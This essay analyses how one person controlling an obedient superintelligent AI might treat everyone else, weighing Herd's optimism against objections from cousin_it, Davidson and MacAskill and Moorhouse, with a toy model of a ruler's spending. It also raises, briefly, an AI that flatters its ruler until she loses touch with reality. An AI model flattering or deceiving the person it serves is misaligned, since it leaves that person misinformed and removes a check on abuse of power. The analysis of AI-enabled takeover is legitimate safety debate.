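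Revenge does not depend on present danger. A Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940, eleven years after his exile. Stalin may still have feared Trotsky's influence abroad, but he also had old reasons to hate him. Most people who want revenge hold back at least partly because they fear retaliation. A ruler with nothing to fear could punish all the enemies she had made on her way to power, although she might lose interest once they no longer mattered.

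Some rulers seem to want submission for its own sake. Under Stalin, people went to labour camps for telling jokes about him. The punishment may have been defensive, since a joke can show listeners that others share their doubts. A post-scarcity ruler would have no such need to defend herself, so if she still imprisoned people for laughing at her, it could only be because she minded being laughed at.

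Fear gives rulers of very different characters the same reason to repress, so their conduct would probably vary more without it. A tolerant ruler could release political prisoners she had been afraid to free, while a vindictive one could arrest people she had left alone out of fear. The modest average effect of job security in Young's and Ritter's data would then be a poor guide to what any particular ruler would do.

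## What unlimited resources would change for a ruler with superintelligent AI

If fear no longer shaped what a ruler did, her own wishes would matter far more, and a superintelligent AI could carry out almost any of them. Seth Herd and cousin_it debated in 2026 what this would mean for everyone else. They exchanged drafts for about a month, revising in response to each other's points, but still disagreed when they published.

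Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built an AI this powerful, or that it acted on human morality instead of one person's orders. But if one is built anyway, Herd thinks that one person in control of an obedient superintelligence would be less dangerous than many people who each had one, because sooner or later somebody would use theirs to build a terrible weapon or seize power. cousin_it replies that defences would improve too, and that people without power have usually suffered as a result.

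### Why Herd is optimistic

Herd expects a good or very good outcome in 90 to 99 per cent of cases in which one person gains control of a superintelligent AI and keeps it. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to get that control. He says he is very unsure of these figures and found hardly any earlier analysis of the question.

Herd starts from the claim that no past ruler was truly secure. None could prevent his own death, and most monarchs risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost their thrones. Herd agrees that powerful people have often been cruel, but he blames the struggle for power, which he says makes people worse. He expects power that nobody can contest to make them better.

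This makes Herd's claim hard to refute. If every king was insecure because someone might have killed him, no king, cruel or kind, can be evidence for or against the claim. Herd therefore has to rely on psychology and on his view of what caused past cruelty.

Herd attributes most of it to greed, ignorance and incompetence. In the Soviet Union's "Ryazan miracle", a regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a superintelligent AI would have known the promise was absurd, and she could have produced the meat without him. Herd also discusses Russian nobles, who in his view exploited their serfs mainly for money and committed some of their worst abuses when they faced ruin. He admits he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models, so this example is weak evidence.

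These changes would make the ruler less harmful, but not a better person. Herd expects her to improve because he thinks people's characters depend heavily on their circumstances. She would hear her critics call her a tyrant, and she could ask her AI whether they were right, knowing she would risk nothing if they were. Herd thinks this is roughly how people grow. He expects that after decades or centuries, most rulers would want others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

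When a commenter doubted this, Herd replied that he did not expect anyone to change their values. He wrote that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that a ruler with even slight goodwill would only have to tell the AI to improve people's lives. This argument replaces the value change in his essay with cheap generosity, another of the three routes from security to kindness. It is easier to defend because it does not require adults to change much, but it leaves the ruler's subjects dependent on whatever she wanted when she took power.

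### What cousin_it expects

cousin_it thinks that history is still a good guide, because people with power treat others worse the less power those others have. He imagines a head of department who is ruder to the junior clerk than to the senior one. His main example is that Leopold II treated the Congolese far worse than the Belgians, which Herd puts down to the rubber trade.

cousin_it's next example is harder to dismiss. The early United States did not need Native Americans or their labour, and this did not protect them. Herd replies that Americans drove them out to get their land, another resource that his ruler would not have to take from anyone.

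His reply works if she wants land for crops or minerals, which she could get elsewhere, but less well if she wants a particular place. Suppose she decides to turn a country's whole coastline into uninhabited wilderness. The people who live there are in her way, however rich she is. She could easily build them better houses inland, and probably would if she cared about them at all, but they would still have to leave.

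A ruler with resources to spare for her favourite creatures might prefer other creatures to humans. cousin_it suggests that she could design new ones, or keep a few of the people she liked and discard the rest. Herd doubts that many people would want this. Neither has evidence, since no ruler has had this option.

A well-meaning ruler with the wrong beliefs could still do great harm. She might impose conversion therapy on gay people, or try to create something like the New Soviet Man, the selfless citizen communists hoped to produce. Herd includes such mistakes among the risks but expects an honest and extremely capable adviser to correct most of them in time.

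cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an adviser of this kind. Rulers have always liked yes-men, he writes, and he cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict what officials do. A flattering AI could let a ruler drift into a world of her own, in which other people seemed less and less real. Herd answers that an AI clever enough to run the world would not flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to order it to, and she would remember giving the order, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice. But he concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to order the flattery.

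Even an honest AI may not lead a ruler to question her values if she only asks it how to act on them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether advanced AI would lead people to good values, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice but seldom whether it is mistaken. A ruler might ask her AI how to get more people to attend prayers and receive excellent, truthful advice. But she wouldn't learn whether she ought to make them pray unless she asked, or unless someone had built the AI to raise the subject.

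cousin_it also questions whether anyone would ever be free of scarcity. If several rulers had powerful AIs, each would need resources to compete with the others, and those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win. Herd expects such a contest to be brief. The post-scarcity ruler has already won it, so the objection does not apply to her, but it does apply to anyone who hopes that a handful of rich and powerful people would all be generous. They could be vastly richer than anyone alive today and still feel that they had nothing to spare.

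### Comfort and the passage of time

Several commenters doubted that a comfortable ruler would bother to improve. One argued that moral progress usually comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people seldom seek out. People who sense that something is wrong with their lives often try entertainment and shopping first, and examine themselves only when these stop working. A superintelligent AI could give a ruler distractions that never stop working.

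The same commenter imagines a three-year-old in control of the AI. The child gets whatever he asks for, faces only the difficulties he requests, and matures only if he asks to. Nobody would expect him to become a wise adult. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an adult ruler has already learned a lot about other people. But she learned much of it because parents, friends and colleagues could refuse her things, and no one could after she took power.

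Herd relies heavily on time, arguing that if the ruler has any chance of rethinking her life on a given day, she is almost certain to do it over centuries. The commenter objects that she could first ask the AI for something that would prevent this, such as altering her mind so that she never feels doubt.

Suppose that each day there is a one in 10,000 chance that the ruler asks the AI to help her reconsider her values. Over a century, the chance that she asks at least once is about 97 per cent. Now suppose there is also a three in 10,000 chance each day that she makes a request that rules out reconsidering. The chance that she reconsiders first is then one in four, and more time does not improve it. Herd thinks people rarely bind themselves in this way, because it means giving up freedom. But a ruler might bind herself unintentionally, through a request meant only to stop her feeling guilty.

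Herd answered the complaint about comfort by arguing that a ruler with ordinary goodwill does not need to improve, which avoids relying on value change. This is partly reasonable. A complacent ruler who gave one kind order on her first day and then spent eternity at leisure might be better for her subjects than an earnest one who kept thinking of new ways to perfect them. However, if the first order contained a serious mistake, a complacent ruler would be the least likely to notice.

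### The wish for other people's esteem

Another commenter thought Herd's argument proved too much. Many people already live in almost complete physical safety yet remain anxious about what others think of them. A dictator with the same anxiety would want to control her country's culture so that people kept a high opinion of her.

Herd called this a good point, but replied that fear of embarrassment is much milder than fear that rebels will torture your family to death. He added that wanting approval may even help, since the simplest way for a ruler to become popular is to give people what they want, and her AI would know that beating people does not improve their morale. She could also have the AI make everyone admire her, but Herd thinks compulsory admiration is much less appealing.

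Some people probably enjoy admiration only when they believe it is sincere. A singer who learned that her manager had paid the audience to cheer might never enjoy applause again. But some people mainly want deference, and they may enjoy it more when they know it is reluctant. Herd accepts that being horrible can win some contests for status.

Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* had argued over the same question the year before. One held that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want concerns other people, whether that means being loved unconditionally or making everyone cower. The commenter found this mildly reassuring, because a ruler who wants something from human beings has to keep some alive. Another replied that dictators commonly choose fear, and that an AI could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human companion, so an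 uncaring ruler might not need people even for company.

The second commenter also rejected the idea that people's basic needs are ever fully met. Two hundred years ago, nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity, but many people in hot countries now do. If standards keep rising in this way, Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis becomes less useful for making predictions about very rich people, because they may continue to feel that they lack something material, however extravagant.

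Even with unlimited resources, esteem differs from food or housing because one person's share can reduce another's. An AI can build a billion houses, but it cannot make everyone the most admired person in the world. A ruler who wanted to rank above everybody else would already have that, so this desire might not trouble her much further. But a ruler who wanted people to admire her more each year would never be satisfied, nor would one who compared herself with the heroes of the past.

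### Who would end up in control

Herd's case depends on what an ordinary person would do, but whoever gets the AI might not be ordinary. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that people vary enormously in kindness and that those willing to seize the world are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He especially worries about rulers who would hurt people out of sadism or revenge.

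Herd thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, though he accepts that such people are more common among the powerful. He estimates that they make up 1 to 10 per cent of likely rulers. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much more likely they are than other people to gain control, which nobody has measured because this kind of power has never existed. If exactly 1 per cent of people are sadists, and they are eleven times as likely as anyone else to gain control, one ruler in ten will be a sadist. If they are a hundred times as likely, it will be about one in two.

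Whether the ruler became benevolent would also depend on how they came to power. Davidson is concerned with a person who takes over the world, which requires ambition and few scruples. Herd thinks control is most likely to fall to whoever is president of the United States at the time. A president has competed fiercely for office, but has also had to persuade millions of voters and many colleagues to trust them. Herd notes that people often gain power because they seem trustworthy and cooperative. This is only modestly reassuring, because manipulative people can also seem trustworthy.

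A decent person might refuse to take over even if no one would get hurt. Herd expects such a person to change their mind once an AI warns that the alternative is much worse, perhaps the death of everyone. Such a warning would persuade decent people with good judgement, but also anyone who already believed the world needed them.

Davidson shares part of Herd's optimism. He thinks people with these traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and a world leader with extremely advanced technology would have less to gain by mistreating others. A person who seized power ruthlessly might therefore behave more morally afterwards, just as a swindler who inherits a fortune may never cheat anyone again because he no longer needs to. But this reasoning applies only to harm done for gain. Wealth would not satisfy a sadist, whose aim is the suffering itself, and a narcissist's wish for admiration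 may keep growing.

### Whether people with everything turn to moral aims

Economists have a more formal reason to expect very rich people to be generous, which MacAskill and Moorhouse set out and then criticize. The more people spend on themselves, the less each extra pound adds to their satisfaction. Spending on others can lose its value much more slowly, because saving a thousandth life does as much good as saving the first. As someone grows richer, another pound should eventually do more for their moral aims than for their comfort. After that, even a person who cares only slightly about others should spend almost everything on them.

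The argument depends on how the ruler's satisfaction changes as she spends more. The simple model below illustrates this, though it doesn't come from any writer in the debate and its weights are arbitrary. A ruler divides R units of resources to maximize her total satisfaction. She keeps c for herself, gives g to her subjects, and may spend m on a pet project, such as a monument that she wants to be as large as possible.

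Suppose her satisfaction from keeping c units is ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Each doubling of c then adds the same amount, and an extra unit adds about 1/c, so it adds less the more she already keeps. The table shows what she does with 500 units and with 10,000 under four sets of wishes, rounded to whole units.

| Her satisfaction | With R = 500 | With R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln c + 0.01 ln g | Keeps 495, gives 5 | Keeps 9,901, gives 99 |
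| ln c + 0.001g | Keeps 500, gives 0 | Keeps 1,000, gives 9,000 |
| ln c + 0.001g + 0.002m | Keeps 500, gives 0 | Keeps 500, spends 9,500 on the project, gives 0 |
| ln c + 0.01 ln g + 0.002m | Keeps 495, gives 5 | Keeps 500, spends 9,495 on the project, gives 5 |

In the first row, the value to her of each extra unit falls at the same rate whether she gives it to her subjects or keeps it. She gives until the last unit is worth the same to her either way, which requires 1/c = 0.01/g, so the amount she gives (g) is always a hundredth of the amount she keeps (c). She gives about 1 per cent whether she has 500 units or 500 billion. The commenter who doubted that needs are ever met assumed something similar, that each extra pound matters less but never stops mattering.

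The second row is the case that optimists hope for. Each unit she gives her subjects adds 0.001, while each unit she keeps adds more than that until she has kept 1,000, and less afterwards. With 500 units she therefore gives nothing, and with 10,000 she gives 90 per cent. An observer who knew her when she had 500 would have thought her completely selfish and would be surprised by her later generosity, although her values had not changed.

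In the third row, she cares about her subjects as much as in the second, but she also wants a monument. Each unit spent on the monument adds 0.002, however large it already is, which is twice what a unit for her subjects adds. After keeping 500 units for herself, she therefore spends everything else on the monument, and her subjects get nothing whether she has 10,000 units or 10 million.

Herd says that a ruler needs only slightly more goodwill than ill will toward her subjects for them to do well. This ruler bears her subjects no ill will, but she still gives them nothing because she would rather have something else. Herd mentions that a ruler might value other projects more than people's welfare, but thinks most would find room for both.

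They might, if the projects had limits. Suppose the monument in the third row added 3 ln m instead of 0.002m, so that each extension pleased her less than the one before. With 10,000 units, she would then spend 3,000 on it, keep 1,000 and give away 6,000. A ruler who wants the tallest tower in the world can build it and turn to other things, but one who wants her tower to grow for ever will never finish. The all-or-nothing result in the third row also depends on treating both wishes as linear. Real wishes probably aren't exactly linear, so a real ruler might split her resources more evenly.

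How much a ruler sacrifices by being generous therefore depends on more than whether she has enough houses and food. She could always use the resources she gives away for something else, and if she has a project that never satisfies her, giving them away still means giving up something she wants. Greater wealth lets her do more of whatever she never gets enough of, which may be helping people, securing her legacy or punishing old enemies. Growing richer does not change how much she cares about each.

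Only a change in her values could do that. If, after fifty years of reflection, the ruler in the third row came to value each unit for her subjects at 0.003 instead of 0.001, she would abandon the monument and give them 9,667 of her 10,000 units. If she had only 300 units, she would keep them all even after that change. Whether Herd is right that secure people become better therefore matters far more when a ruler is very rich, but her wealth is not evidence that he is right.

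MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples of selfish wishes that might never be fully satisfied. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. They might collect galaxies as other people collect stamps, or fill space with shrines to themselves. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone, but a collector could want more galaxies without enjoying each one.

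Present-day billionaires are the nearest thing to a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse put their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5 per cent, this earns $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent. They could give sixteen times as much without becoming any poorer. This looks more like the first row of the table than the second, and MacAskill and Moorhouse take it as weak evidence that far greater wealth would not greatly raise the share people give. The evidence is weak partly because some billionaires leave their fortunes to charity when they die, which an annual figure can miss. Much of their wealth is also in shares of companies they control, and they may care more about keeping control than keeping the money.

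### Where a ruler's reflection might lead

Most people think so little about ethics that the effects of long reflection are hard to guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People agree today that health and prosperity are good, partly because these help with almost any aim. A ruler who could provide both without effort would have to decide what they were for, and people agree much less about that.

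Herd expects most rulers to arrive at similar conclusions because he thinks most people share the motives that lead to them. One commenter compared him to a Christian who cannot imagine anyone living forever without turning to God. The comparison is slightly harsh, since more people want to be happy and free than share any one religion. But a ruler can want freedom for himself without concluding that everyone should have it.

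Outside pressure has also produced some of the agreement that exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Mormon Church, which the US government had been pressing to end polygamy. The church gave it up in 1890 after its president received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People often come to believe sincerely in a change they first made because they had to, but nobody could pressure a post-scarcity ruler into making one.

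The same essay also mentions the possibility that self-expression values spread because liberal societies have done better economically. If so, the trend may not continue in a world where human labour is worth nothing. A ruler with a superintelligent AI would govern such a world and would lose no income by being illiberal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was truly valuable and pursue it. They doubt it, but they judge the dictator by whether the future would achieve most of the good it could, which is a very high standard. A ruler might fail that test by leaving billions of galaxies empty and still treat every living person well. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about reflection count heavily against the hope for an almost perfect future but less against Herd's more modest hope that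 people would live comfortably.

### A small share of a vast total

The ruler could make her subjects rich by giving away a very small share of her wealth. If her AI raised the world's output a thousandfold and she gave 1 per cent of it to everyone else, they would share ten times what the world produces now. The average person would be ten times as well off if the population stayed the same. If output rose a millionfold, giving away one part in 100,000 would have the same effect. This is the strongest part of Herd's case, because she would have to give up very little.

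cousin_it is unconvinced that she would give even 1 per cent. If people were naturally that good, he argues, rich countries would not have so much homelessness that they could easily prevent. But housing the homeless costs today's taxpayers money that they would notice, and the ruler would notice nothing. His example shows that people's concern for strangers is often weak. It does not show that it is zero, and a weak concern could be enough here.

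But her subjects benefit from her growing wealth only if her gift to them grows too. The ruler in the fourth row of the table gives five units when she has 500 and still gives five when she has 10,000, because she prefers to spend the rest on enlarging her monument. Five units may be enough for her subjects to live well materially, but if they barely feed her subjects, that won't change as she gets richer. The population could also grow, leaving less for each person, and the average might hide large differences between the people she considers her own and everyone else.

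Even if the ruler gave her subjects a great deal, they would have no power to keep it. People with a legal right to an income can go to court if the payments stop, but her subjects could only ask her to resume them, with nothing to offer in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse put much of their hope in trade between people with different values. For example, a minority that cared about the welfare of conscious computer programs could pay an indifferent majority to treat the programs well. This requires the minority to own something the majority wants. If one person controls everything and needs nothing, nobody else can offer her anything in exchange for a concession.

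Herd does not think that losing political power would make people's lives much worse, because people in democracies have little say and do not feel that they have much. Although a single vote hardly ever decides an election, voters together do remove governments, and politicians know it. cousin_it cites India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, by his account, stopped with independence. A post-scarcity ruler could prevent famine without giving anyone a vote. But many disasters are not food shortages, and the example suggests that governments attend more closely to a disaster when the people suffering it can vote them out.

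A gay man under a ruler who believed in conversion therapy might own a beautiful house, have perfect health and never need to work. Today he could use his money to hire a lawyer, publish a complaint or move abroad. Under her rule, the machines that built his house would also enforce her law, and he would have no other country to move to.
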